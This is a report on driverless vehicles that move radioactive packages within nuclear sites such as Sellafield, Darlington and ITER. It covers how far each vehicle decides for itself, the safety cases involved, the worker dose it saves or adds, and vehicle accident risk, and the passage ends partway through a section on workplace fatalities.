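# Driverless transport of material in nuclear facilities: worker safety and the assurance needed before operators withdraw

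## What is moved inside a nuclear facility, and what does it mean to take the operator out of the loop?

Driverless transport in a nuclear facility is the movement of fuel, waste packages or other hazardous loads on a vehicle with no driver aboard. The journeys are mostly short and slow, between two buildings on one site or between the bays of one store. The term covers two different changes. In the first, a person still controls or watches the vehicle, but from somewhere safer. In the second, nobody makes the routine decisions, and people come only when something has gone wrong. In the nuclear industry, an operator is a person at the controls or the screens, and the company that runs the site is called the licensee.

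### One box from an old silo to a new store

The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo at Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria, north-west England, went into service in 1952 to hold the metal casings of fuel from Britain's earliest reactors. It contains more than 3,200 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, which needs shielding but gives off too little heat to need cooling. Some of the waste may ignite by itself in air, so argon fills the silo. The site's new store received its first box of waste from the silo in December 2023, and Sellafield Ltd's *‘Box-in’ day* describes the whole transfer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's independent regulator, had reviewed the steps at the silo in detail before the work began, in its *Agreement to commence active commissioning of the Pile Fuel Cladding Silos* (2022).

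Operators first load the waste, using a grab on a remotely operated crane to lift it from the silo and drop it into a three-cubic-metre stainless-steel box. They also have to judge what they have picked up, because nobody knows exactly what the silo contains. ONR wanted their instructions to include a set of questions for describing the waste, and guidance on bookmarking anything odd in the video.

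A hatch then closes to keep the argon in, and a trolley carries the lidded box to a hoist, which lowers it to a handling area. There a robot bolts the lid down and swabs the outside for loose contamination. The box is then weighed and put into a shielded transport flask. The box weighs about 1.5 tonnes empty and 5 tonnes full, according to Sellafield Ltd's *What is the Box Encapsulation Plant Product Store and Direct Import Facility?*. Someone must now decide whether the lid, the swab and the radiation readings are good enough to release the flask.

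That release decision usually gets too little attention in discussions of driverless vehicles. In trials without radioactive material, the bolting robot lost its alignment, and the repair work set off unintended movements that caused minor damage. Engineers eventually found that the fixings holding the robot to the floor had come loose. People can miss a step too. In February 2019, in another Sellafield plant, a container of vitrified waste (waste melted into glass) went on to decontamination with its lid unwelded because staff had not properly followed their procedures. Nothing escaped, but the lapse led to a formal enforcement notice against the company, which ONR's *Improvement Notice served on Sellafield Ltd* (2019) describes. A vehicle that collects whatever is on the loading spot would have moved that container despite the unwelded lid.

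Sellafield's drivers travel by road under armed police escort, and planning for a single package can take seven or eight weeks, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. On the way, people decide whether the road is clear, when to give way and what to do if the transporter breaks down. ONR's *Onsite transport logistics and emergency arrangements SEP Package supporting MSSS retrieval project* (2019) describes an inspection of the on-site transport of a different waste package. The inspectors examined safe carriage, management, handovers, training and emergency planning, very little of which is steering, and found the arrangements compliant.

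At the store, a crane lifts the flask in from the road bay. The lid bolts are removed and the flask is moved behind a shield door before operators remotely remove the lid, lift out the box and put it in its allotted place. The order matters because the door and walls provide the shielding once the flask is open. A person or an interlock (a device that blocks one action until another condition holds) has to confirm that the door is shut and that no one is on the flask's side of it.

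The last step is to record what is in the box. A store accepts only packages that meet its stated conditions, and it may keep this box for a hundred years, so a later generation will depend on what today's staff wrote down. ONR's inspectors noticed that the silo's video system overwrote its footage after 30 days, although staff used that footage to describe the waste. Sellafield Ltd had to set out how it would keep what might be needed later.

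The company rehearsed the process before moving any waste. Sellafield Ltd's *BEPPS-DIF takes delivery* (2020) describes the arrival of an empty package by the same route in August 2020. The company later ran a dummy package through the full cycle from road bay to vault, which operators used to check their written instructions, according to Sellafield Ltd's *New store is ready to take on boxes*. The plan for real waste was also staged. The company would fill two boxes and hold them at the silo, fill ten more, and send all twelve to a store before beginning routine operation. About 2,200 boxes should eventually come out of this silo, and the new store can receive nine a day.

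### What can hurt people on the way

External radiation is the hazard people think of first. The package wall weakens gamma rays from the waste but does not stop them all, so even an intact package exposes anyone nearby to radiation.

Contamination, by contrast, is radioactive dust or liquid that escapes and settles on skin or surfaces, or enters the lungs. It requires a breach, so regulators put a good deal of effort into seals. When ONR (2025) reviewed changes to a package design that the French authorities had already approved, its engineers considered, among other things, the new size of a gasket on a plug that passes through the lid. In February 2014, a drum packed with the wrong filler ruptured at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Nobody was below ground, because the mine was already closed after a salt truck caught fire nine days earlier. Voyles,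 Chun and colleagues (2018), in *State-of-the-Art of Robotic Handling of High-Consequence Materials*, recount that people stayed out for about a month, during which they had almost no way of finding out what had happened.

Criticality is a risk only with fissile material, chiefly certain forms of uranium and plutonium. If enough of it comes together in the wrong shape, or with water around it, a chain reaction can sustain itself and give off an intense burst of radiation. Designers prevent this by limiting the mass in each package and controlling the spacing between packages. Where a vehicle parks can therefore matter, because two packages that are safe apart may not be safe side by side.

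The weight of the loads and equipment is also a hazard. In November 2024 an unsecured railway wagon at Sellafield rolled about 60 metres and hit another. The two waste containers were unaffected and there was no radiation risk, but ONR (2025) judged that the people doing the shunting could have been seriously harmed. In April 2025 steel ropes fell from an overhead crane while contractors were replacing them, and ONR (2026) again found a real danger to workers but no radiological risk. Nuclear containers are much stronger than the people working beside them, so a driverless vehicle that never damages a package could still crush someone.

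A container's strength depends on its class. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which is responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, distinguishes industrial packages for material of low activity, Type A packages for limited quantities, and Type B packages, which have extra resistance to accidental damage and carry highly radioactive loads. Standards are less uniform on a private site. Hussein (2016), in *Movement of Radioactive Material Sellafield Site*, notes that some packages at Sellafield hold licences under the international transport regulations, while others comply only with the site's own requirements. One flask may therefore withstand a collision that another would not.

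### Dose, and the ways to reduce it

Effective dose measures the radiation a person receives, weighted for the harm it is likely to do to the body. The unit is the sievert, and workplace figures are in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* (2017) limit an adult employee to 20 mSv in a calendar year, with a separate limit for the lens of the eye. The reasoning, according to teaching notes from the University of Glasgow, is that a worker who received the full 20 mSv every year would face an average predicted risk of death of about 1 in 1,300 a year. Most UK radiation workers average under 1 mSv a year, compared with roughly 3 mSv from natural and other background sources, according to *IRR17 (12)* from the radiation-protection consultancy Ionactive.

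Collective dose is the sum of the doses received by everyone exposed, measured in person-millisieverts (person-mSv). In an invented example, a driver, an escort and a radiation monitor each receive 0.01 mSv per transfer, giving a collective dose of 0.03 person-mSv. The yearly total would be about 0.4 person-mSv at one transfer a month and about 11 at one a day, the rate Sellafield expects to reach. If the same three people did every daily transfer, each would receive 3.65 mSv a year, still far below the limit. Sharing the work among thirty people would reduce each person's dose but not the collective dose.

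Three things bring dose down: less time near the source, more distance from it, and more shielding in between. For a small source they combine in one expression:

dose = (dose rate at 1 metre × hours) ÷ (distance in metres)² × (½)ⁿ

where n is the number of half-value layers of shielding, each thick enough to halve the radiation. Half an hour at one metre from a source giving 0.1 mSv an hour means a dose of 0.05 mSv. At five metres it is 0.002 mSv, and two half-value layers cut that to 0.0005. Right beside a large flask the dose falls off more slowly with distance than the formula suggests. Shielding is effective but heavy: some of the self-shielded boxes that Sellafield uses for waste from an old storage pond weigh 29 tonnes, and staff check the contents by cameras in the lid, as the Nuclear Industry Association's *Sellafield clean up skips ahead after triple first in legacy pond* reports.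 Taking the driver out of the cab works on time and distance instead.

Doses are already so low that the dose limit gives a licensee little reason to buy a driverless vehicle. The stronger reason is the duty to reduce doses below the limit wherever that is reasonable. An employer can breach this duty under UK law even if no one exceeds 20 mSv. The United States may abandon a similar duty. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep its dose limits but drop the principle of holding exposures "as low as reasonably achievable". The Energy Department had already stopped using the principle.

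### Remote, guided, autonomous, unattended

Under remote control, a person still makes every decision and directs every movement, but from a distance. The silo crane works this way and removes almost all of the radiation dose, so autonomy is not the only way to protect workers.

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows a fixed or pre-set route and stops when something is in its way. The National Nuclear Laboratory's *Procurement Specification for A Small Automated Guided Vehicle (AGV)* (2023) describes one intended for trials on a non-radioactive test rig. The vehicle had to carry at least 600 kg along lines of QR-code tape and position itself to within 10 millimetres. If it lost the line over a set distance, it was to stop and report an error. It also had to stop if a safety-rated scanner detected any object within a set zone, called the protective field.

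An autonomous vehicle also chooses or changes its own route using its sensor data. The software that does this, called the planner, can find another way around a closed road, where an AGV would wait. *SafeMove* describes one such system for waste packages, from the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis and the Oxford Robotics Institute. The protective layer consists of the sensors, interlocks and brakes that can stop the vehicle whatever the planner commands, and it must be independent of the planner.

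Unattended operation means that nobody watches the vehicle unless called. The term describes staffing, not the type of vehicle. A simple AGV can run unattended in a locked store, and a very capable autonomous vehicle can have a person walking beside it (attended operation) or watching it on a screen elsewhere (remotely supervised operation).

Engineers describe people as being in, on or out of the loop, and published scales of autonomy divide the range more finely. One can sort most cases by asking who starts a move, who can stop it, and who must notice a fault.

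| Arrangement | Who or what sets the route | Who starts a move | Who or what can stop it | Who or what must notice a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Operator, throughout | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| AGV, remotely supervised | Engineers, in advance | Operator or store controller | Operator or protective layer | Operator, helped by onboard sensors |
| Autonomous vehicle, remotely supervised | Planner, during the journey | Operator or schedule | Operator or protective layer | Operator, helped by onboard sensors |
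| Either vehicle, unattended | Engineers or planner | Operator or schedule | Protective layer, or anyone who reaches a stop button | Onboard monitoring, which must then call someone |

A person in the loop has to act for the move to continue. A person on the loop watches a move that continues without them and can interrupt it. A person out of the loop no longer watches for problems, even if they started the move. Sellafield's planned transport system, for example, would begin each trip with a manual "go" and then involve no operators until it arrived. A stop button is useful only to someone who already knows that something is wrong.

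A site could take people out of the loop for some steps of a transfer, such as the drive, and keep them in it for others, such as the release check and the opening of the flask. *Potential use of robotic systems in UK GDF*, a study of Britain's planned deep disposal facility for waste, makes a similar distinction. It treats highly automated operation as credible, but describes automating high-level decisions, such as how to handle a package of unexpected size or shape, as a further challenge.

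### The terms of a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018) calls for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For the silo box, one claim is that the flask would survive a fire on its transporter. The argument is that the flask meets the international fire test, and the evidence is computer modelling of the heat and stress in its structure.

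A risk meets the UK legal test of being "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Although the flask passed the fire test, ONR's specialist still recommended that Sellafield Ltd consider fitting fire suppression to the transporter's engine.

Defence in depth means using several independent barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident. The box has a bolted lid, the flask around it has another, and a low speed limit makes a hard impact unlikely. Each barrier has to be justified without assuming that an earlier one worked.

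An integrity level is a graded reliability requirement on a safety function, such as stopping the vehicle before the flask hits someone. The general standard IEC 61508 uses levels SIL 1 to 4, and the machinery standard ISO 13849 uses PL a to e. For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 2 allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000.

The operating domain is the set of places, loads, speeds and conditions for which someone has shown the vehicle to be safe. The National Nuclear Laboratory specified its conditions as indoors, on a level floor without steps, between 5 and 35 degrees Celsius, and under ordinary industrial lighting. These conditions do not cover moving a five-tonne box on a wet road in the dark, even if the temperature is within range.

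A safe state is a condition the vehicle can hold without danger until people decide what to do. For the laboratory's AGV, this meant stopping at once and staying put if the power or the wireless link failed, with a way to lower the load by hand afterwards. A closed flask on a stationary transporter is probably in a safe state for hours. A bare box stopped halfway through a shield door is not, because the door cannot close and somebody has to plan the recovery, which involves making the vehicle and its load safe and retrieving them.

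## Where do driverless vehicles already carry nuclear loads, and how much do they decide?

In the best-documented cases, driverless vehicles decide very little. A person orders the journey, engineers have already laid out the route, and the vehicle only has to follow it and stop in the right place. Of the vehicles described below, only two are meant to find another route when a road is closed. One is part of a Sellafield project that won proof-of-concept funding in 2024, and a person drove the other throughout its demonstration.

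### A fork truck that takes orders

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina keeps special nuclear material (the American legal term for plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) in stainless-steel canisters. Each canister sits inside a 9975 package, a steel drum holding insulation and several nested containment vessels. Workers have traditionally handled and opened these packages by hand. *Demonstration of Automation Technology for Nuclear Materials Handling* (Stafford, Brown and Mancuso) describes a trial at the site's national laboratory in which machines did much of that work.

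A driverless fork truck picked up pallets of four packages and delivered them to a robot for inspection and opening. The truck could lift 909 kg to a height of 1.2 metres and position itself to within 6 mm, guided by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. That weight limit allows about 227 kg per package, including its share of the pallet. The truck could not have lifted even an empty Sellafield silo box.

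An operator at a computer chose which pallet to move, when to move it, and which predefined locations to move it between. The truck drove itself between those locations but did not have to judge whether a move was a good idea. The engineers also installed a video camera that could pan, tilt and zoom, so that the operator could supervise each move remotely.

The robot had the harder task, using eight different tools to take a package apart. To open a containment vessel, it held the lid still while a motorized turntable rotated the body underneath. In a permanent installation, an operator at one central workstation would control the truck and the robot and approve the results of automated inspections, so a person would still help decide whether a package was fit to go on to the next step. The laboratory had not yet connected everything this way for the demonstration.

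Stafford and colleagues conclude that automation can do many of these tasks reliably, efficiently and safely. But they don't report the number of moves, stops or errors, any measured reduction in dose, or whether the packages held plutonium at the time. The trial is decent evidence that a driverless fork truck can handle packages of this shape and weight, but it gives almost no indication of how often one would fail over a year of daily use. The laboratory was still working to make the technology mature enough for nuclear facilities.

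### Flask carriers for Ontario's reactors

Ontario's vehicles had much heavier loads to carry. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) was about to strip and rebuild the four reactors at its Darlington station. Its crews had to take radioactive tubes and fittings out of each reactor vault and bring in tools and new parts. According to OPG, moving things in and out of the vault would take about 70 per cent of the project's effort.

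Material Handling & Logistics' *Nuclear waste that Handles Nuclear Waste* (2014) describes a demonstration of two AGVs at the Michigan factory of their manufacturer, Fori Automation. The larger one could carry 60,000 lb (about 27 tonnes), and the narrow one could take about 7 tonnes through a doorway one metre wide. Both used magnetic guidance and could position themselves to within 5 mm. Earlier refurbishment projects had used carts on rails for the same work.

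The planned route ran from the vault through airlock doors to the outside, where the shielded flask would start its journey to a disposal site. Some stretches left only about half an inch between the load and the wall. Back in the vault, the vehicle would dock itself at a charging station for 12 minutes, enough for the next round trip.

The magazine expected the flasks to hold spent fuel rods, which is probably a mistake. OPG described their contents as the project's 8,800 radioactive components. Workers removed the fuel separately with remote-controlled tools and put it in water-filled bays before dismantling began.

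The AGV followed a magnetic strip on the floor, so it did not choose its route. A spotter holding the controller would walk with it in and out of the building. Fori's director of business development argued that moving the flasks manually would take a whole crew to make sure that nobody hit anything. The AGV would remove most of that crew, but the operation would still be attended, with one person walking near a flask of radioactive metal.

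OPG bought two of the AGVs and first used them while training workers on a mock-up reactor. Staff there found more uses for them, such as carrying large tool sets into the vault and installing them. In the summer of 2016, less than 70 days before the first reactor shut down, OPG had scheduled the AGVs for almost all of the project's material handling and expected them to save about 19 days. Fori's director put the cost of an idle power plant at $1 million a day, so the saving might have been worth about $19 million if both figures are right.

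The rebuilding began in October 2016, and the last of the four reactors was complete in March 2026. OPG describes workers sending the old tubes to a waste-processing building in protective flasks, but does not name the vehicle that carried them. The two machines had been bought, used in training and written into the schedule, so they probably did work in the vaults. But the schedule was drawn up before the first shutdown, so it cannot show how many flasks they carried, how often they stopped or whether the 19 days materialized.

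### A hundred-ton transporter at a fusion plant

In Ontario a person could walk beside the load, but that will not be possible during much of the maintenance at ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, because the fusion reaction makes the components and the space around the reactor radioactive. *Assessment of navigation technologies for automated guided vehicle in nuclear fusion facilities* (Vale, Ventura and colleagues, 2017) sets out what the ITER transporter has to do.

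The transporter is about the size of a bus and can weigh up to 100 tons in total. A powered pallet slides under a shielded cask and carries it between docking stations around the reactor and a second building, where equipment goes for repair or storage. Each floor of the reactor building is roughly the size of a football pitch, and a lift moves the vehicle between floors.

The specification calls for the vehicle to run in an "autonomous configuration", meaning it has its own power supply and onboard controls while a supervisory system monitors it. In normal running, however, it follows a predefined path between two locations, as an AGV does. Engineers have developed software to find good paths for such a large vehicle in crowded buildings, but the software calculates them before the journey begins.

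Problems arise when a vehicle may need to leave its path. If it strays too far, it may have to take a different route back to normal operation. If it breaks down completely, a rescue vehicle may have to reach it along an unmarked route. Vale and colleagues therefore compare lines on the floor with paths that exist only in software.

Following a fixed line is simple, and the vehicle's steering sensors can trigger an emergency stop as soon as it drifts off. Changing the route is harder, and if the line is a buried wire, someone has to enter the building and cut a new slot in the floor. A software path can go anywhere the building allows, and control-room staff could test a new one in virtual reality before using it, but the vehicle then needs accurate position data at all times. This flexibility mostly helps people plan a rescue, and it doesn't require a vehicle that chooses its own route during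 routine work.

Other requirements also reflect the absence of people. Staff must be able to rescue all equipment remotely after a failure. The vehicle has to restart after a power cut without recalibration, and its radiation-sensitive parts should last 2,000 hours at the highest radiation level or be easy to replace. The design life is at least 30 years. These requirements were still a specification in 2017, when Vale and colleagues assessed the navigation technologies against them and proposed a solution.

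### What Sellafield asked for

The Sellafield transport project would put a driverless vehicle on site roads that other traffic and pedestrians also use. Sellafield Ltd was building new long-term stores to take packages from several old ones around the site, which would increase journeys from monthly to daily. According to Innovate UK's *Game Changers challenge* (2023), the company hoped to begin active commissioning of the new facilities and have fully automated transfers within five years.

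These are probably not the store for silo boxes, which was about to receive its first waste. The loads may also be more sensitive. The company wanted to move both "waste and product packages", and "product" at Sellafield usually means plutonium or uranium separated from spent fuel. The transfers have to comply with safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

Planning is the obvious bottleneck. Each move takes seven or eight weeks to plan, so staff have about two moves in preparation at any time if there is one journey a month, and would have about fifty if there were one a day. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the delay to the complexity of the site's operations and logistics, which staff have to agree weeks in advance. A driverless vehicle would end the wait for a driver, but staff would still have to establish when a road is free and whether the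 receiving store is ready. Unless those arrangements also change, the site might be unable to use the vehicle every day even if it is available.

The company's stated reasons were mostly about capacity. It wanted to depend less on the availability of drivers and vehicles, and it estimated that simpler operations, steady throughput and less downtime in the plants that receive the packages could be worth £1 million to £5 million a year. It also listed reducing risk, but it did not base its case on radiation dose, which is unsurprising because most workers' doses are already low.

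The central requirement was that, after the manual "go", the vehicle should travel from point A to point B and stop there without involving operators. The vehicle had to be self-powered, fail-safe, able to work in all weathers and built as a single unit, without a trailer. It had to accept packages of different sizes and shapes, so its weight and balance could change from one trip to the next.

The vehicle also had to stay in constant, secure contact with its base and with the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the armed police who escort packages today. It was to send a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that it was working, and to report faults and breakdowns. Sellafield Ltd suggested that developers might also duplicate critical parts and add more shielding or containment around the load.

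None of that requires the vehicle to choose its own route. An AGV on one fixed road could in principle meet the requirement to go from A to B without operators. The company described the harder abilities as an aspiration: holding a map of the whole site, serving various plants and stores, recognising obstacles and road closures, and coping with unmarked crossroads and pedestrian crossings. Some quieter parts of Sellafield lack the road signs expected on a public highway, so a system trained on ordinary British roads would have fewer of its usual cues there.

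People may still be watching the load throughout a journey made "without involving operators", because regulatory requirements call for cameras to monitor the package at all times and the vehicle must stay in contact with the police. It is unclear from the published requirements whether any of these people would also be responsible for noticing that the vehicle was drifting towards a kerb. If they were, the operation would be remotely supervised rather than unattended.

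### From seven studies to two contracts

The money came through Game Changers, a programme that funds early work on Sellafield's technical problems. The National Nuclear Laboratory (2023) told suppliers at the start, in October of that year, that a full procurement might not follow, depending on the outcome of the challenge.

The Cumbrian business group BECBC reported in *Game Changers funding announced for seven cutting-edge autonomous transport projects* that seven companies had won funding for feasibility studies: Academy of Robotics, Ada Mode, Cyclopic, Delkia, Digital Concepts Engineering, IDV Robotics and Ribble Valley Robotics. Each grant was worth up to £10,000, enough for a business case and a project plan but not a vehicle.

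At least two of the seven progressed further in July 2024. National Nuclear Laboratory's *Complete autonomous system for the secure transportation of nuclear material* (2024) records an award of £249,771 to IDV Robotics, which has worked on autonomous systems for defence for almost 20 years. National Nuclear Laboratory's *Autonomous Transport System* (2024) records £207,312 for Digital Concepts Engineering, whose project aims include shorter planning times. Innovate UK had described the usual grant at this stage as £30,000 to £60,000, so both awards were more than three times the top of that range.

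The £457,083 awarded to the two companies might pay for a convincing demonstrator, but it is small compared with the cost of putting a heavy vehicle into nuclear service. The contract with Digital Concepts Engineering ran for about six months, from 9 September 2024 to 21 March 2025 (National Nuclear Laboratory, 2024). The award to IDV Robotics allowed for an extension if more funding became available.

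The project's progress since then is much less clear. Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield celebrates 10 years of nuclear clean up innovation*, from September 2026, reviews the programme's first decade. It highlights a small inspection drone, a camera that overlays radiation readings on live video, and sensors for storage cans, but not autonomous transport. That is only weak evidence that the project has stalled, because the programme has supported more than 125 proof-of-concept projects and the company named only three.

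The programme's terms may also keep results private. Suppliers keep the intellectual property in what they develop. If Sellafield Ltd decides to buy a system, it may share the lessons with all potential bidders, but it will leave out anything commercially sensitive. An engineer at a rival firm or another nuclear site might therefore learn little from the first trials.

The original timetable now looks tight. Five years from autumn 2023 ends in late 2028, about three and a half years after the end of the Digital Concepts Engineering contract. Sellafield Ltd took more than three years to go from delivering an empty package by road in August 2020 to moving the first real waste from the silo, with human drivers. Much of that time probably had more to do with the silo than with the road. But a driverless vehicle requires more evidence than one with a driver, and most of the work to produce it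 comes after the proof of concept.

### Other robots, other industries

Sellafield already uses robots for plenty of other work. In *Sellafield Technology Radar*, Sellafield Ltd's chief technology officer highlights a robotic arm in old gloveboxes, machines that cut up waste containers, drones that inspected a 52-metre chimney before its demolition, and underwater vehicles that map and clean storage ponds. Most of these inspect things or dismantle them in place. Sellafield Ltd's *Calling all robots* lists moving special nuclear material as one of three jobs for which the company sought robotic help, alongside remote work at height and package inspection.

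Driverless vehicles have a longer record in ordinary industry. Vale and colleagues mention a Portuguese transformer factory that began using four wire-guided AGVs in 1990–91 to connect 120 working locations with two automatic warehouses. In mining, Rio Tinto controls drilling equipment and very large haul trucks at a site in Western Australia remotely from a central hub, according to Sellafield Ltd's survey *Sellafield Radar*. Removing drivers from the cabs can thus leave people making the decisions elsewhere. The survey also describes conversion kits that would let existing vehicles drive themselves or work as a fleet. The German company ARX makes one of these kits, and seven European militaries are testing its robotic systems. The survey treats coordinated fleets of autonomous vehicles at Sellafield itself as a future use.

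The closest nuclear example of route-changing is the system in *SafeMove*. Its software removes a blocked path from its map and calculates the next-shortest route, but a person did all the driving in the demonstration. In the table, a vehicle counts as replanning only if it can change its route during a journey without human approval. The table also includes the small AGV that the National Nuclear Laboratory specified for its test rig.

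| Case | Load | Route and guidance | What the vehicle decides | Where people are | Status | Replans its own route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River fork truck | Pallet of four 9975 packages, up to 909 kg | Between predefined locations, by lidar | How to steer between the two points | At a workstation with a camera view | Demonstrated | No sign of it; an operator orders each move |
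| Ontario AGVs | Flasks of reactor parts, and tools; up to 27 tonnes | Reactor vault to the outside, by magnetic strip | How to stay on the strip and dock | A spotter walks alongside | Used in training; work in the vaults probable but unconfirmed | No |
| ITER cask transporter | Shielded cask; up to 100 tons in total | Between docking stations and a repair building, on a predefined path | How to follow the path | Away from the vehicle, with a supervisory system monitoring it | Specified, as of 2017 | Not in normal running |
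| UK laboratory's test-rig AGV | At least 600 kg, non-radioactive | Test rig, by QR-code tape | How to follow the tape and when to stop | Nearby or remote | Specified, as of 2023 | No |
| Sellafield transport system | Waste and product packages of various sizes | Site roads; developers to propose the guidance | How to drive from A to B after a manual "go" | At a base, with continuous camera coverage | Proof of concept funded in 2024 | Hoped for, not required |
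| System in *SafeMove* | None in the demonstration | Business-park roads, by lidar and a stored map | Which way to go, including around blocked paths | At the wheel throughout | Software demonstrated with a human driver | Designed to, but not yet shown while driving itself |

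## Which harms to workers does it remove, and which does it add?

A driverless vehicle spares the driver a radiation dose and the risk of injury in the cab. Official figures suggest that this dose is usually small, and workers still have to go near the vehicle to load, check, repair or recover it. Vehicle accidents may matter more than radiation. In mines that already use driverless trucks, the people in danger have mostly been outside the truck.

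### How much of the dose comes from driving

The US Department of Energy sorts its workers' radiation doses by occupation, which gives a rough idea of how much transport contributes. Its sites include weapons plants, laboratories and waste stores. Hagemeyer and Holcomb (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure Report for CY 2024*, put the workers' collective dose at 9,268 person-mSv in 2024. Truck drivers received 19 person-mSv of that. The report's table of doses by occupation counts only people with a measurable dose.

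| Occupation | People | Collective dose (person-mSv) | Average dose (mSv) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transport workers | 111 | 78 | 0.70 | 0.8% |
| – truck drivers | 50 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.2% |
| – equipment operators | 42 | 48 | 1.14 | 0.5% |
| Security guards | 338 | 58 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| Handlers, labourers and helpers | 361 | 146 | 0.41 | 1.6% |
| Mechanics and repairers | 295 | 217 | 0.74 | 2.3% |
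| Plant and system operators | 988 | 707 | 0.72 | 7.6% |
| Radiation monitors and technicians | 1,206 | 1,104 | 0.92 | 11.9% |
| All occupations | 16,308 | 9,268 | 0.57 | 100% |

Workers who monitor radiation received 58 times as much collective dose as truck drivers, and a driverless vehicle does not remove the need for their release checks. Mechanics received 11 times as much as the drivers, and the many sensors on a driverless vehicle may add to their work.

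Job titles are a crude guide to tasks, though, because a truck driver may help with loading and a monitor may walk beside a moving package. The department's waste facilities accounted for 1,992 person-mSv. Even if every transport worker in the department had received their whole dose at those facilities, transport would make up about 4 per cent of that total. Adding every handler, labourer and helper would raise the share to about 11 per cent. Monitors who accompany loads could raise it further, but driving is probably a small part of the dose from waste work.

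The case for removing drivers is probably strongest for equipment operators, whose average dose was twice the department's average. But some of that dose has little to do with transport. At West Valley, a former reprocessing site in New York State, equipment operators supported the demolition of the main process building, which accounted for nearly half of the site's dose.

Workers at some sites already receive very little radiation, so driverless transport cannot reduce their dose by much. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, only 15 of the 828 people monitored in 2024 received a measurable dose, and their collective dose was 2.7 person-mSv. Replacing every driver there could not reduce the collective dose by more than that in a year, and would probably reduce it by much less.

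In 2024 the waste facility at the Savannah River Site shipped its largest volume of transuranic waste (waste containing elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium) in ten years, yet the site's collective radiation dose fell by 23 per cent. Many other jobs changed at the same time, so this is only weak evidence that transport contributes little to the dose.

French figures show a similar pattern. *La radioprotection des travailleurs en 2024* (2025), from the French nuclear safety authority ASNR, reports that logistics and maintenance workers received 71 per cent of the nuclear sector's external dose. ASNR counts fuel-cycle transport separately, in a group with naval propulsion and weapons, so "logistics" does not include it here. The workers who reprocess fuel and manage waste received less than 1 per cent of the sector's dose, an average of 0.07 mSv each. A logistics and maintenance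 worker received the highest individual dose, 19.59 mSv.

The published figures are less helpful for fuel, because they do not show how much dose came from moving it and how much from maintaining the plant around it. The Energy Department's fuel-processing facilities recorded a collective dose of 73 person-mSv in 2024, shared among 356 people. *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) puts the average at 530 person-mSv for each US light-water reactor. Collective dose at separate spent-fuel stores rose by 56 per cent in 2024, but the change was not statistically significant.

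### When recoveries cancel the saving

A driverless vehicle can also add dose, mainly when it stops somewhere awkward and people have to go and get it. A simple balance, with invented numbers, shows how often that can happen before the vehicle does more harm than good:

net saving = (transfers × workers removed × dose per transfer) − extra maintenance dose − (recoveries × dose per recovery)

Suppose a site makes 250 transfers a year, and two workers each receive 0.02 mSv per transfer. Removing both workers avoids 10 person-mSv a year. If extra maintenance adds 1 person-mSv a year, the net reduction is 9 person-mSv, minus 1 person-mSv for each recovery. Nine recoveries a year, about one every six weeks or 3.6 per cent of transfers, would cancel the reduction.

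The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Dose saved before costs (person-mSv a year) | Recoveries that cancel the gain | Share of journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 9 a year | 3.6% |
| One worker still walks beside the vehicle | 5 | 4 a year | 1.6% |
| Each worker receives 0.002 mSv per transfer | 1 | None needed; maintenance cancels it | 0% |
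| Each recovery costs 0.2 person-mSv | 10 | 45 a year | 18% |
| Each recovery costs 5 person-mSv | 10 | Fewer than 2 a year | 0.7% |

The original example probably overstates the benefit of the driverless vehicle. If the same two people did every transfer, each would receive 5 mSv a year, about 13 times the average for the Energy Department's truck drivers with a measurable dose. The saving of 10 person-mSv is more than half the combined dose of all 50 of those drivers. A site with well-shielded flasks may be closer to the row in which maintenance alone cancels the saving.

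An average dose per recovery can also hide a very high one. Workers might receive almost no dose retrieving a closed flask from an open road, but retrieving an unshielded box stuck halfway through a shield door could give them more dose than driverless transport avoids in a year. Designing for remote recovery therefore matters for dose as well as for convenience.

A site could replace each invented number with a measurement. Workers could measure the dose per transfer by reading electronic dosimeters before and after each stage (loading, driving and unloading), because a driverless vehicle may remove only the driving dose. The site should take the number of transfers from the receiving store's records and schedule, since the store's design capacity may be much higher than the number of boxes that arrive.

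The site needs to count the journeys that end with a person approaching the vehicle to recover it, first in trials with dummy loads and then in service. It should subtract the breakdowns of its existing vehicles, because people have to recover those too.

Timed rehearsals at the worst places on the route, combined with measured dose rates around a loaded flask, would give the dose per recovery. The added dose from maintenance is the extra hours mechanics spend on the vehicle multiplied by the dose rate where they work, plus any dose from contamination on its wheels or frame. It also includes the dose from repairing beacons or radio equipment inside a radiation area.

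### Accidents can outweigh the dose

Work-related incidents killed 126 workers in Great Britain in the year to March 2026, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2026). Moving vehicles struck and killed 24 of them, according to the law firm Forbes Solicitors (*HSE publishes latest work-related fatal injury and mesothelioma death statistics*, 2026). This makes vehicles a leading cause of death at work, and only falls from height killed more people, at 31. The vehicle figure covers all kinds of workplace and does not separate fork trucks from lorries and other machines, so it cannot give the accident rate for moving waste on a nuclear site.

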